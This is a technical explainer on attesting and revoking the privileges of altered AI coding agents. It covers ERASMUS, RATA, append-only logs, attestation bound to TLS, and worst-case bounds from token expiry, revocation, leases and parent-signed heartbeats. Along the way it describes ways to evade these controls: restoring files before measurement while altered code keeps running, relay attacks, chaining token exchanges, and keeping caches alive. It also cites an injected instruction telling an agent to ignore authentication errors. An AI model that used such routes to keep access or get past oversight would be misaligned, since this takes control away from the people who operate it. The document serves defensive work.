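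ERASMUS can also vary the measurement interval. After each measurement, protected code uses the secret key and the current time to generate a pseudorandom number, converts it into a wait between a lower and an upper bound, and sets a timer. Other software must not be able to read the timer. A verifier that shares the key can reproduce the schedule, so it can still identify missing records.

ERASMUS also relies on a clock that software can't write to. Otherwise, malware could stay on the device through one measurement, delete the record that reveals it, turn the clock back and leave. The device, now clean, would measure itself again and fill the gap with a good record for the same time.

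On an 8 MHz microcontroller, measuring 10 KB of memory took about seven seconds. A 1 GHz board took 285.6 milliseconds to measure 10 MB, but only 0.015 milliseconds to prepare and send stored records. Seven seconds is a long interruption for a device that controls something dangerous, so Carpent and colleagues consider letting urgent work abort a measurement, which would then be rescheduled. Malware could then abort every measurement and claim that the work was urgent. The researchers leave the choice of which excuses to accept to the verifier's policy.

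### Recording changes as they happen: RATA

However often a device measures itself, some time passes between one measurement and the next. De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon formally define what it would take to remove this gap. The verifier chooses a starting time, and the attacker then gets full control of the device's software. The attacker wins if the verifier later accepts evidence of the approved program even though the program memory differed from it at some moment after the starting time. A scheme is secure if the attacker has only a negligible chance of winning.

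Periodic measurement can meet this standard only if the interval is shorter than the fastest possible attack, and the paper estimates how much processor time that would take. Measuring 4 KB of memory with VRASED takes about 3.6 million processor cycles. If the fastest malware needs a million cycles to enter, act and leave, the device can spend fewer than a million cycles on its normal work between measurements, which is less than 22% of its processor time. The million-cycle figure is an assumption, and the paper notes that some attacks, such as switching on a single output, would need far fewer.

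RATA adds a small piece of hardware that monitors every write to program memory. In the version with a clock, the hardware records the time of each write in a field that software can't change. The field is part of the attested memory, so the keyed hash protects it too. If malware installs itself at noon and erases itself six seconds later, the erasure is also a write, so the field shows 12:00:06. The verifier compares this with the time of the last authorised update and detects the change, even though program memory again contains exactly the approved code.

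Many small devices have no trustworthy clock, so a second version uses the verifier's challenges to mark time. After a write, the hardware waits for the next authenticated request and stores its challenge in the field. If the field still holds an old challenge, nothing has changed since the device answered it. The verifier must never reuse a challenge. It must also authenticate its requests, because an attacker could otherwise hide a recent write by sending an old challenge for the hardware to store.

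The clock version added 1.4% to the logic and registers of an unmodified processor, and the clockless version added less than 5%. RATA also makes most checks faster. If the verifier already has a record of the memory's contents, the device only has to attest the 32-byte field to show that nothing has changed since. *Towards Remotely Verifiable Software Integrity in Resource-Constrained IoT Devices* (2024) reports that this takes about 50 milliseconds for 8 KB of memory, compared with one second for a full VRASED measurement.

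RATA can also establish when every device in a group was clean, which matters if malware moves between devices before each one is measured. Suppose three machines last changed at 09:00, 09:05 and 09:20, and the verifier requests evidence at 12:00, 12:01 and 12:02. If all three pass, the group was in an approved state from 09:20 to 12:00, the period between the latest change and the earliest request. A company running many copies of the coding agent would face the same problem if an attacker moved the altered tool between them.

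The security proof does not carry over directly to a coding agent. On RATA's microcontrollers, instructions run from program memory, so restoring that memory removes the malware. On an ordinary computer, the harness loads a tool's code from disk into working memory and runs it from there. If the harness loads the altered test runner into a long-running process and the attacker restores the file six seconds later, the process can keep running the altered code for hours while the file on disk matches the reference value. In the formula above, *d* would still be six seconds.

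### Change-triggered measurement and append-only logs

The equivalent for an agent is to measure when something changes instead of on a schedule. Operating systems can notify a program when another program writes to a file, so the attesting environment could hash a harness file after every write. But if the attacker restores the file before the attesting environment reads it, the hash will be the approved one. The attesting environment should therefore record the write as well as the resulting hash, as RATA's hardware does.

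Measuring code before it runs is safer still. RFC 9334 describes this approach for computers that start in stages, where each stage measures the next before handing over control. A harness could load tools through a protected loader that reads each file once, hashes the bytes, records the hash and then runs those same bytes. If the loader reopened the file to run it, an attacker could replace the file between the two reads.

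Hashing a whole directory creates a similar opportunity. If the hashing takes several seconds, an attacker can move altered code into a file the program has already hashed and restore the file it is about to read. VRASED prevents this on small devices by blocking interruptions during a measurement. On a larger machine, the attesting environment could lock the files or hash a read-only snapshot of them.

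These records are useful only if the attacker can't erase them. An append-only log protects them by combining each new entry with everything before it:

new value = SHA-256(old value followed by new entry)

The attesting environment keeps the current value in a protected register and signs it when the verifier asks. The log can be kept in ordinary storage. Suppose the register holds value A after the harness loads the approved test runner in the morning. Loading the altered version at noon produces value B, and loading the approved version again produces value C. The harness now has the same files as in the morning, but C differs from A, and nobody knows a practical way to find an entry that would bring the register back to A. If an attacker deletes the noon entry from the log, the value the verifier calculates from the remaining entries no longer matches C.

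ERASMUS can do without such a chain because the verifier knows the schedule and can count the records. Changes follow no schedule, so without the chain the verifier couldn't tell an hour without changes from one whose entries had been deleted. But the chain can't reveal changes that the attesting environment never recorded. A log of measurements taken once a minute would still miss 90% of randomly timed six-second changes.

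A Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip in many computers, contains registers that work this way. They reset to a fixed value when the machine restarts, so a verifier also needs to know about restarts. A draft in the IETF listing would let a verifier subscribe to evidence and event logs from network equipment with a TPM, so the equipment could send them without waiting for a request. That would shorten ERASMUS's collection delay, though the draft covers network devices, not agents.

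### Fresh evidence on an open connection

The check-to-use problem also affects an agent's connections, which can outlast the state the agent was in when it opened them. The coding agent might open an encrypted connection to the deployment service at 09:00, prove the state of its harness, and keep the connection open all day. If it sends a deployment request over that connection at 12:05, the proof is more than three hours old.

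*Dynamic Attestation for AI Agent Communication* (Jiang and Wang, 2025), an Internet-Draft, addresses agents whose model, tools and policies may change, on no fixed maintenance schedule, while a connection stays open. The connection uses Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. Under the draft, the other party must be able to obtain fresh evidence before carrying out a high-impact operation. This evidence must cover both the platform and the agent's current state, and it must be cryptographically bound to that connection. The mechanism should also be light enough to work without a full new TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up a connection.

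Tying evidence to the connection prevents a relay attack, in which the altered coding agent passes the deployment service's nonce to an unaltered copy on another machine and returns that copy's evidence as its own. The nonce would be new and the measurement recent, but the evidence would describe the wrong agent. The service can detect the substitution if the attesting environment includes a value unique to the connection in what it signs. The attesting environment must obtain that value itself rather than accept it from the agent.

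The draft specifies no protocol for meeting these requirements. It advises implementers to limit how long evidence remains valid within a session, and to request new evidence when that time runs out or when they detect a relevant change. The draft was a first version and expired on 17 May 2026. The IETF group it was addressed to has since adopted a broader document on combining attestation with secure connections. IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* lists a version dated 15 September 2026 with the same title as a June draft, *Security Goals and Use Cases for Integrating Remote Attestation* (Mihalcea, 2026). This is the closest thing to a successor, although it covers secure connections in general.

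The same IETF page lists a September 2026 proposal for remote attestation with exported authenticators. Exported authenticators let a party prove something about itself over a TLS connection that is already open, which is roughly Jiang and Wang's second requirement.

Even evidence that meets both requirements describes the harness only at the moment of the operation. The attacker could use the altered test runner to insert a back door into the code, restore the original tool and then let the agent deploy the code. The agent would pass a check made immediately before deployment. The deployment service could detect the earlier change only if the evidence included a history, such as an append-only log.

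### Protecting the measuring component

All these methods depend on isolating the measuring program and its signing key from the attacker. The same isolation is needed for the clock if the evidence uses timestamps, the timer if the schedule is random, and the register if there is an append-only log. A TPM protects its registers but doesn't inspect files, so other software has to send it the hashes. That software needs the same protection, because a TPM records whatever hash it receives, even a false one.

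Running the measuring program as a separate process on the coding agent's machine gives it only weak protection. The agent runs commands, and if any of them runs with administrator rights, an altered tool may be able to stop the measuring process, replace it or read its key. Running the agent in a virtual machine and measuring it from outside would protect the measuring program better.

The strongest protection that RFC 9334 describes is specialised hardware that resists someone who opens the chip, disturbs its power supply or extracts a key from its electrical emissions. ERASMUS, however, does not protect its clock against physical tampering, and De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon exclude attackers who alter the hardware or physically extract secrets from it. Research published since 2025 has shown that people with physical access to a server can defeat some widely used trusted execution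 environments and, in certain cases, extract the keys that sign evidence. A company that runs the coding agent on its own locked-up servers is less exposed to these attacks than one that accepts evidence from machines that other people physically control.

The verifier also needs reason to believe that the signing key belongs to a genuine attesting environment. The key may originate inside the device, or the manufacturer may generate it elsewhere and copy it in, in which case the factory must also keep it secret. Either way, the manufacturer or the company vouches for the matching public key. If an attacker can add their own key to the verifier's list of trusted keys, they can sign fresh evidence about a harness that nobody has measured.

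## How long a modified agent keeps its privileges

A modified agent that already holds a valid token keeps its access until the token expires or someone revokes it. The company can calculate the longest the agent could keep access from seven quantities, most of which the company sets.

### Where the exposure window begins and ends

The exposure window begins when the harness changes and ends when the last guarded action that a service accepted from the altered agent finishes. A guarded action is one that an enforcement point checks before carrying it out.

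Published figures often cover only part of the time a modified agent keeps its privileges. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, defines a "zombie window" from the revocation of a parent agent to the last successful authentication by one of its sub-agents, which leaves out the time before anyone notices a problem. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) measures from the theft of a signing key to its revocation, but tokens issued during that time stay valid until services learn of the revocation. A product advertised as ending access within ten seconds of revocation may still leave a modified agent working for several minutes after the change.

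The definition also leaves out actions that nobody checks. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) derives a related limit by assuming that every action an agent can take passes through the issuer of its authority, which it calls its most demanding assumption. Tool servers that keep their own tokens violate it. If the altered test runner finds a database password in a configuration file, none of the calculations below limits how long the attacker can use it. The paper also notes that its limit applies to exposure rather than harm; an attacker may need only one call to copy a customer list.

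### Two upper bounds

The following derivation is original, but it uses comparisons from an appendix to RFC 9334 (Birkholz et al.).

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | Maximum age of the evidence when the verifier issues a token | 60 seconds |
| L | Token lifetime | 300 seconds |
| s | How far an enforcement point's clock can run behind the verifier's | 5 seconds |
| M | Measurement interval | 60 seconds |
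| D | Time from a measurement to the decision to revoke | 2 seconds |
| P | Propagation delay, from that decision to enforcement at the last service | 8 seconds |
| F | Longest time an accepted action takes to finish | 30 seconds |

Suppose nobody revokes anything. Evidence that still matches the reference value must come from a measurement made before the change. The verifier rejects evidence older than A, so it issues the last matching token no later than A after the change. That token lasts for L. A service with a slow clock accepts it for up to s longer, and an action that begins at the last moment takes up to F to finish. By expiry alone, the window is at most:

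A + L + s + F = 60 + 300 + 5 + 30 = 395 seconds

In the example, the attesting environment measures the harness just before the attacker replaces the tool at 12:00:00. At 12:01:00, the verifier issues a token that expires at 12:06:00. The deployment service's clock is five seconds slow, so the service accepts a deployment at 12:06:05, which finishes at 12:06:35.

Now suppose the company also revokes. The next measurement comes no later than M after the change. The company's software decides to revoke within D, the last service starts refusing calls within P, and any action it has already accepted finishes within F. By revocation, the window is at most:

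M + D + P + F = 60 + 2 + 8 + 30 = 100 seconds

The measurement happens at 12:01:00, the decision follows at 12:01:02, and the last service starts refusing the agent at 12:01:10. A deployment accepted just before then finishes at 12:01:40. Clock error doesn't add to this total because no service has to compare its clock with an expiry time.

Access ends at whichever limit comes first, so the smaller bound applies, here 100 seconds.

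The revocation bound holds only if the measurement detects the change, the revocation message reaches every service and the verifier stops renewing the agent's tokens. The message should name the agent, not just its current token. Otherwise the agent could keep using a second token that the verifier issued on old evidence before finding the mismatch.

Expiry needs no message, but the verifier must still require recent evidence for every token. Many OAuth systems instead give the client a refresh token, a long-lived credential for obtaining new access tokens. If a refresh token works for 30 days without a new measurement, A is 30 days, no matter how short L is. Neither bound holds if the attacker restores the file before each measurement while the altered code continues to run in memory, because the verifier will keep renewing the token.

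Clock error can also affect A. If the attesting environment's clock may be five seconds fast, a 60-second limit admits evidence up to 65 seconds old, so A is 65 seconds.

F is easy to underestimate because a service may accept work long before starting it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the local process exit, while a remote queue still holds a message that can produce an effect. If the altered coding agent schedules a deployment for midnight, F is nearly 12 hours in both sums. The deployment service can prevent this by rechecking the agent's status when the job starts.

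### Which settings matter

The token lifetime makes up about three quarters of the expiry bound, and the measurement interval makes up 60% of the revocation bound. The table shows the effect of halving each term separately.

| Term halved | Bound by expiry | Bound by revocation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 395 seconds | 100 seconds |
| A, to 30 seconds | 365 | 100 |
| L, to 150 seconds | 245 | 100 |
| s, to 2.5 seconds | 392.5 | 100 |
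| M, to 30 seconds | 395 | 70 |
| D, to 1 second | 395 | 99 |
| P, to 4 seconds | 395 | 96 |
| F, to 15 seconds | 380 | 85 |

As long as revocation works, shortening the token lifetime L alone doesn't lower the overall bound unless L is less than five seconds, because only then does expiry come first. Cutting both L and the maximum evidence age A is more practical. With A at five seconds and L at 60 seconds, the expiry bound is also 100 seconds, and it doesn't depend on a message being delivered.

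A and M are often linked. If the attesting environment measures only on a schedule, the latest available evidence can be up to M old when the verifier issues a token. Measuring every 30 seconds would then let the verifier set A to 30 seconds too, cutting both bounds by 30 seconds. If the attesting environment could measure within one second of every write, the revocation bound would fall to 41 seconds. Faster messages would save at most another eight seconds, so the company would do better to reduce F.

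The two-second decision time assumes software makes the decision. If a person has to approve each revocation and takes 15 minutes, the revocation bound rises to 998 seconds, so the expiry bound of 395 seconds applies instead. In this example, any decision that takes longer than 297 seconds comes too late to reduce the worst case. The verifier still has to refuse new tokens during the review, or the agent keeps its access until the person decides.

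### When the message is lost

If the revocation reaches the repository host but a network fault keeps it from reaching the deployment service, the repository host refuses the agent from 12:01:10, while the deployment service accepts its token until 12:06:05. The bound on how long the modified agent keeps its privileges therefore returns to 395 seconds. Detecting the mismatch does not shorten this, because the verifier may have issued the token at 12:01:00 using evidence from before noon.

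Halving the token lifetime would save 150 seconds when messages fail to arrive, but nothing when they get through. The company can quote 100 seconds only for periods when delivery works. When delivery fails, it should expect a modified agent to keep its privileges for up to 395 seconds.

### The average is much shorter

These bounds assume the worst possible timing. Suppose instead that the attesting environment takes a new measurement whenever the verifier issues a token, the agent replaces each token exactly when it expires, and the change happens at a random moment. The current token's remaining life is then equally likely to be anything from 0 to L, with a mean of L/2, or 150 seconds for a 300-second token.

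Two common practices lengthen the average:

- If the evidence is always *a* seconds old at issue, the mean time from the change to expiry is *a* + L/2. The whole of *a* counts, because a token issued up to *a* seconds after the change can still depend on a matching measurement. If the age varies evenly from 0 to 60 seconds, the mean is 180.
- Agents usually renew their tokens early to avoid interruptions. An agent that renews a 300-second token every 240 seconds always has between 60 and 300 seconds left, so its mean is also 180 seconds, even with fresh evidence.

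With a measurement every minute, the mean wait between a change and the next measurement is 30 seconds. If D and P always take their full two and eight seconds, the last service refuses the agent 40 seconds after the change on average and 70 seconds at worst. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) found a similar ratio of average to maximum delay in a test of propagation alone. Its broker, a program that checks an agent's requests before executing them, checked a revocation service for updates every five seconds. It began refusing requests 2.6 seconds after a revocation on average and 5.2 seconds at most. That test covered one broker, whereas P must cover the slowest of all the services an agent can use.

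The average is a reasonable estimate for a faulty update that arrives at an arbitrary time. For a deliberate attack, the company should use the maximum, because the attacker may be able to choose the time. Signed tokens often contain a readable issue time, so an attacker who can read the agent's token can wait for a renewal and then replace the tool.

### From seconds to actions

How much an attacker can do in 100 seconds depends on how fast the agent acts. In one of Deochake's tests, five agents kept working after the operator shut down the agent that directed them, because their OAuth tokens lasted an hour. They made 175 tool calls in the 44.7-second observation period, or about 3.9 a second. At that rate, agents with the coding agent's settings could make about 270 calls in the 70 seconds before the last service refuses them, or about 1,430 in the 365 seconds before the token is no longer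 accepted.

*The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) measures risk as the number of calls per second times the token lifetime. An agent that makes 100 calls a second can make 6,000 calls with a 60-second token. Parakhin proposes limiting a credential by number of uses instead of by time. In a simulation, a 50-call limit allowed exactly 50 unauthorised calls after revocation, and that bound holds at any call rate. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but doesn't show how the scheme would perform in a real system.

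Parakhin counts from the revocation. Before it, an altered agent could exchange each used-up credential for a new one for as long as the verifier accepts old evidence. Counting from the change, an agent that makes *v* calls a second with *n*-call credentials can make at most:

*v* × A + *n* = 100 × 60 + 50 = 6,050 calls

To bring the total close to 50, the attesting environment would have to take a new measurement for each credential, or two per second at this speed. The limit also applies to each capability separately, so an agent with one credential for the repository and another for deployment would have two allowances.

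### Short tokens exchanged for longer ones

The 395-second bound covers a single token, but services often let a client exchange one token for another. *RFC 8693*, the OAuth standard for token exchange, describes the exchange as a one-time event that doesn't tightly link the two tokens. The first token's expiry may influence the second's, but it doesn't have to. Revoking the first token doesn't revoke the second unless a particular system adds that feature.

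The lifetimes therefore add up. Suppose the coding agent exchanges its five-minute token, just before it expires, for a cloud credential that lasts an hour. With a clock error of up to five seconds at each check, the window is at most:

A + L₁ + s₁ + L₂ + s₂ + F = 60 + 300 + 5 + 3,600 + 5 + 30 = 4,000 seconds

That is more than 66 minutes. The 100-second bound no longer applies either, unless the revocation also reaches the services that accept the cloud credential.

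In ordinary deployment systems, a credential can outlast the job that requested it. GitHub recommends that automated jobs exchange an identity token for a cloud provider's access token, so that nobody has to store a permanent cloud password. Its documentation describes the access token as valid for a single job, but the provider decides how long it lasts. At AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, credentials obtained with an identity token last one hour by default, so a two-minute job could leave behind a credential that works for another 58 minutes. Customers can set the duration to anything from 15 minutes up to the role's maximum, which is between one and 12 hours.

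The infrastructure-management service Spacelift's support page *Why does my GitHub OIDC token expire after 5 minutes* advises customers to exchange their five-minute GitHub token for one that lasts ten hours, because jobs can wait in a queue for longer than five minutes. With a ten-hour token and the coding agent's other settings, the bound on how long a modified agent keeps its privileges becomes 36,400 seconds, or slightly over ten hours.

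The simplest remedy is to forbid a new token from outliving the old one. AWS sets a similar limit on sessions started through SAML, a standard for signing in through another organisation. The session ends after the requested duration or at the limit in the sign-in response, whichever comes first.

Standards writers have not settled whether a new token may outlast the one presented for it. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), an Internet-Draft on tokens for calls between an organisation's own services, allows this. The March 2025 version (IETF, *Txn-Tokens*, 2025) prohibited it unless the issuing service had signed the presented token itself, but the IETF had reversed the rule by July 2025. The argument for the change is that these tokens last only minutes and authorise one transaction. Under the 2026 draft, the issuing service sets its own policy and should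 consider whether the short lifetime is protection enough.

The same draft lets a service replace a transaction token with a longer-lasting one, and recommends limiting the number of replacements. Without a limit, an altered agent could extend its access indefinitely. Capping each token's lifetime does not solve this. For example, when one AWS role session opens another, AWS limits the new session to an hour, but a chain of three such sessions could last almost three hours if the company's permissions allow it.

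Sometimes the second token has to last longer, as in Spacelift's queues. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes a way to revoke such tokens. Every token refers to its parent and the service checks the whole chain, so revoking one token disables everything derived from it. This check delays each call, and the delay grows with the length of the chain.

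### Sessions that outlive their tokens

A service may check a token only when a connection opens. Suppose the deployment service then keeps the session open for up to eight hours. The coding agent could open it with an old token at 12:06:05 and still be deploying after 8 p.m. The session length S joins the expiry sum:

A + L + s + S + F = 60 + 300 + 5 + 28,800 + 30 = 29,195 seconds

Birkholz and colleagues warn about this case. A relying party may use an attestation result throughout a connection, but it must stop using the result once it no longer considers it fresh. They suggest comparing the time of each operation with the token's expiry time. The deployment service can store that expiry time when the session opens and check it before every deployment, which restores the 395-second bound.

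To restore the 100-second bound as well, the service has to find and close the agent's open sessions when a revocation arrives. If it only adds the token to a list that it checks when a session starts, the existing session continues. An idle timeout is not a substitute, because an agent that keeps sending requests never triggers it.

### Cached decisions

Services also save time by storing their last decision about a caller. Birkholz and colleagues allow evidence and results to be reused, which is valuable where producing them takes a lot of computing power or energy. But any calculation of how long a modified agent keeps its privileges has to include the time for which a service keeps a decision.

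Suppose the deployment service remembers an approval for C = 600 seconds and doesn't look at the token again during that time. If it approves the agent just before the token expires, the expiry bound becomes:

A + L + s + C + F = 995 seconds

Stored approvals delay revocation in the same way. If the service approves the agent just before the message arrives and then relies on the stored approval, the bound becomes M + D + P + C + F, or 700 seconds, so the company's fast measurement and delivery make little difference.

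A cache doesn't always lengthen the delay by its full duration. *Sovereign Execution Broker* used a five-second cache and five-second polling, but the longest delay was 5.2 seconds, not ten. Each poll presumably refreshed the cached status, so the two periods overlapped. If a gateway and the service behind it cached the decision separately, their delays could add up.

A cache also determines what happens when a service can't get new information. In 1,000 test cases, the researchers cut the broker off from the revocation service, and each time the broker refused requests once its stored status had expired. A broker that kept using the expired status would have accepted the agent until the agent's token expired, or for longer if the broker had also stopped checking tokens.

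Some caches restart an entry's expiry timer on every use, so an altered agent that calls once a minute could keep a ten-minute approval valid indefinitely. The deployment service can avoid this by giving each stored approval a fixed end time no later than the token's expiry, and by deleting the approval when a revocation arrives.

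## Credentials that expire unless renewed

A company can cut off a modified agent without notifying any service if its verifier issues short-lived tokens and requires a new measurement before each one. Suppose the coding agent's current token runs from 11:58 to 12:03. The attacker replaces the test runner at noon, and at 12:02 the agent requests its next token. The attesting environment hashes the harness, the digest doesn't match the reference value, and the verifier doesn't issue the token. At 12:03 the repository host and the deployment service stop accepting the agent's calls because its only token has expired.

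Credentials that expire unless renewed don't depend on a revocation message that could get lost, and the verifier needs no record of which services the agent uses. But each unmodified agent has to prove its state again every few minutes for as long as it runs.

### Leases and recent evidence

This method comes from research on shared file storage. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) define a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. They wanted workstations to keep local copies of a server's files without using outdated ones. A workstation with a lease could read its copy without asking the server, and the server would not change the file until every leaseholder agreed or the leases expired. If a workstation crashed or the network failed, the server only had to wait for the outstanding leases to expire before changing the file.

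For widely shared files, such as system commands, Gray and Cheriton suggested a simpler arrangement in which the server regularly broadcasts one message that extends every workstation's leases. To change a file, the server leaves that file's lease out of the next broadcast and waits for the old one to expire. It doesn't have to contact each workstation or keep a list of them. Refusing to renew an agent's token works the same way, because the agent loses access when its current token expires.

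Leases can be short without losing much of their benefit. In Gray and Cheriton's model, a ten-second lease cut file-checking traffic to 10% of what it would be if workstations checked at every read. Total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. The model used measurements from a single workstation recompiling a program, so the exact figures may not apply to other workloads.

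The server decides how long a lease lasts. For certificates, Rivest's *Can We Eliminate Certificate Revocation Lists?* argued in 1998 that the party accepting the certificate should decide how recent it must be, because that party bears the risk of a wrong decision. An electronic badge-checker at the door of a sensitive room may need evidence of employment that is at most a day old, so a weekly revocation list isn't recent enough. Rivest considered a newly issued certificate the simplest recent evidence, which somebody who was fired yesterday couldn't get. He thought the holder should fetch it, so that a busy service doesn't have to.

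By this argument, the repository host could accept a five-minute-old token when the coding agent reads a file, while the deployment service requires one issued in the last 30 seconds. The token should also contain the time of the measurement, because a new token can be based on an old measurement.

Rivest also proposed giving a certificate three dates, so that it is first guaranteed, then probably valid, and finally expired. A company with the authority to honour an employment certificate for a day can guarantee it for that long. An attestation token is at best probably valid, because the company can't guarantee that nobody will alter the harness in the next minute.

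Rivest's scheme handled stolen keys separately. A bureau would issue a "certificate of health" stating that it had received no evidence that a key was lost or compromised. Renewal after a measurement is stricter because the agent has to pass a test, whereas a key is presumed healthy until someone reports a problem.

### Web certificates and workload identities

Web certificate issuers are moving in this direction, though their certificates last much longer. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, made 160-hour certificates generally available in January 2026. McPherrin (2026), in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*, gives unreliable revocation as a reason. If someone steals a website's private key, many visitors' software stays vulnerable until the certificate expires, which can take 90 days.

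The 160-hour certificates are optional, and the vast majority of Let's Encrypt's certificates still last 90 days, according to its *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans*. Let's Encrypt chose 90 days in 2015 because that was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough for people to renew by hand. It will reduce its maximum to 45 days by February 2028, ahead of an industry limit of 47 days that takes effect on 15 March 2029. Even 160 hours is 1,920 times the coding agent's five minutes, so an agent's tokens have to expire much sooner than these certificates.

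SPIFFE and SPIRE are closer to what an agent needs. SPIFFE is a standard for giving identities to programs instead of people, and SPIRE is software that issues those identities. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Server Configuration Reference* gives default lifetimes of one hour for an X.509 certificate and five minutes for a JWT. Other issuers of SPIFFE tokens allow far longer lifetimes. SPIRL's issuance policies, for example, accept JWT lifetimes from one hour to 168 hours.

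These renewals don't normally involve a harness digest. SPIRE runs a helper program on each machine, which its documentation calls an agent, though it isn't an AI agent. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* explains that when a program asks for its identity, the helper compares properties of the running process with registered values. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Agent Configuration Reference* lists properties such as the user account and the ID of the container image. The image ID identifies the files the container started from, so it would stay the same if an attacker replaced the test runner inside a running container.

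A company could write a plugin that adds the harness digest to these properties. It would also have to make sure the harness is measured again before every renewal, because the helper requests certificates in advance and stores them until a program asks for them.

For AI agents, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests tokens that expire after five minutes unless the agent refreshes them. If someone has revoked the agent's authority, the refresh fails. According to the paper, refreshing adds delay, so the scheme suits transactions that finish quickly.

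### Heartbeat-bound credentials

Deochake instead pairs a long-lived credential with a recent heartbeat, in a design for groups where a parent agent directs sub-agents. A sub-agent's token might last 24 hours, but a service accepts it only with a heartbeat that the parent signed in the last half-minute or so. When the operator shuts the parent down, the heartbeats stop, and the sub-agents lose access even if they are still running.

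The parent creates each sub-agent's keys from its own. It has an identity key pair, and from the private half it derives a second pair for signing heartbeats and a secret for generating its sub-agents' keys. It combines that secret with a sub-agent's identifier to produce the sub-agent's private key. The sub-agent's credential contains a value that ties it to this parent:

binding = SHA-256(parent's heartbeat public key followed by sub-agent's identifier)

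Time is divided into numbered intervals of length Δ, for which Deochake recommends ten seconds. In each interval the parent signs this value:

SHA-256(parent's heartbeat public key followed by interval number)

The 168-byte heartbeat consists of a signature, an interval number, a hash and a public key. The parent sends the same heartbeat to all its sub-agents.

When a sub-agent contacts a service, the service sends it a random challenge. The sub-agent signs the challenge together with the heartbeat's interval number and signature, and returns the result with its credential. The service then makes four checks:

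1. The heartbeat is no older than the maximum age W.
2. The parent's signature on the heartbeat is valid.
3. The binding in the credential matches this parent and this sub-agent.
4. The sub-agent's signature on the challenge is valid.

The service can do all this during a network failure because it needs only its own clock and a stored copy of the parent's heartbeat public key.

A real service would need two checks that the published algorithm omits. First, it must verify the issuer's signature on the credential, as it would in Deochake's OAuth version. The binding is a hash of public values, so without this check anyone who has seen a current heartbeat could forge a credential containing their own key and pass the algorithm's four checks. Second, it must reject heartbeats with future interval numbers. The tested program did this, but the published algorithm rejects only old heartbeats. A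 parent can announce a shutdown with a special heartbeat bearing the highest possible interval number, which might otherwise count as fresh indefinitely.

Cutting off a single sub-agent is harder. The parent is supposed to stop sending it heartbeats while still sending them to the others. But heartbeats don't include the recipient's identity, so the excluded sub-agent could use one copied from a sibling.

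### Why the delay has a limit

With the recommended settings, Δ is 10 seconds and W is 30 seconds. A service accepts a heartbeat if its interval number is at most W/Δ, or three, behind the current one. Suppose the parent signs the heartbeat for the interval starting at 12:01:00, and the operator stops it immediately afterward. Services accept that heartbeat during its own interval and the next three, so the sub-agents keep their access for 40 seconds, until 12:01:40. If the parent stops at 12:01:09 instead, the deadline is the same, and the sub-agents keep their access for 31 seconds.

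The general proof follows the same steps. The last heartbeat belongs to an interval that began no later than the shutdown, and services stop accepting it W + Δ after that interval began. A service whose clock is slow by *s* accepts it for *s* longer. The time from shutdown to the last successful authentication is therefore at most:

W + Δ + *s* = 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds

for a clock error of one second. A fast clock shortens the time, and one that is more than 30 seconds fast can reject even the parent's latest heartbeat.

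The proof assumes that nobody steals the parent's heartbeat key. A thief could keep signing heartbeats until every service received a message to reject that key. Deochake recommends keeping the heartbeat key in protected hardware. The identity key needs the same protection, because anyone who has it can derive the heartbeat key.

### Measured delays and false denials

The table compares the longest delays Deochake reports with the stated limits, which leave out clock error.

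| Test | Measured delay | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 39.2 seconds | 40 seconds |
| Heartbeat every 2 seconds | 7.8 | 8 |
| Heartbeat every second | 4.68 | 5 |
| Three levels of agents | 8.16 | 8 |
| Four levels, 49 agents using a language model | 16.0 | 20 |

The three-level test exceeded its limit by 0.16 seconds. Clock error or the timing of the test's last attempt could account for that, but the paper reports the result as a pass without explaining the excess. A service also has to check a heartbeat for every level in a group, so verification takes longer as the hierarchy gets deeper.

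In the shutdown test, agents with OAuth tokens made 175 calls in 44.7 seconds. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then no more, which was within the 20-second limit. Both groups made about four calls a second, so heartbeats limited how long the agents could act but not how fast.

In another test, an agent received an injected instruction to ignore authentication errors and continue. With only a guardrail (a filter on its prompts and outputs), the agent made 20 calls after revocation. With heartbeats, it kept trying, but the service refused all ten attempts once the last heartbeat had expired. A thief with a copied sub-agent key and heartbeat lost access 13.2 seconds after the parent's revocation. With an OAuth token, the thief would have had access for up to an hour, about 273 times as long, although the paper reports a ratio of 295.

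Heartbeats added 0.71% to the time the language-model agents took to finish their tasks. Verifying one authentication took about 0.21 milliseconds whether there were ten agents or 10,000.

Lost heartbeats can also lock out agents that should have access. In a simulation of 100 sub-agents over 100 intervals, with 10% of heartbeats lost, services wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. An agent should be refused only after missing four heartbeats in a row, which has a probability of 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. The extra refusals probably involved agents still waiting for their first heartbeat. If each agent made one attempt per interval, there were 15 wrongful refusals, and start-up losses would explain about 11 of them. At 1% loss, a refusal occurred even though no agent missed more than one heartbeat in a row, which supports this explanation.

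These figures assume that losses are independent, but real network faults often affect many messages at once. Deochake also simulated agents that pass heartbeats to one another. When each agent forwarded to three others, 10.8% of attempts failed because some agents were never reached. No attempts failed when each agent forwarded to five others.

Giving sub-agents heartbeats for the next three intervals cut false refusals from 0.15% to 0.01%. Deochake argues that this doesn't weaken safety because the operator can still replace the heartbeat key. But services would have to receive the new key, and the design is meant to work without such messages. If a service doesn't receive it, sub-agents could keep their access for up to 70 seconds after a shutdown instead of 40.

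### How large the improvement is

Deochake reports that heartbeats reduce the time sub-agents keep their access 90-fold, from 3,600 seconds with one-hour OAuth tokens to 40 seconds. The reduction is 7.5-fold (300/40) compared with the five-minute certificates the paper also lists. A token that lasts 40 seconds would give the same limit as the heartbeats, and services could check it without a network connection too.

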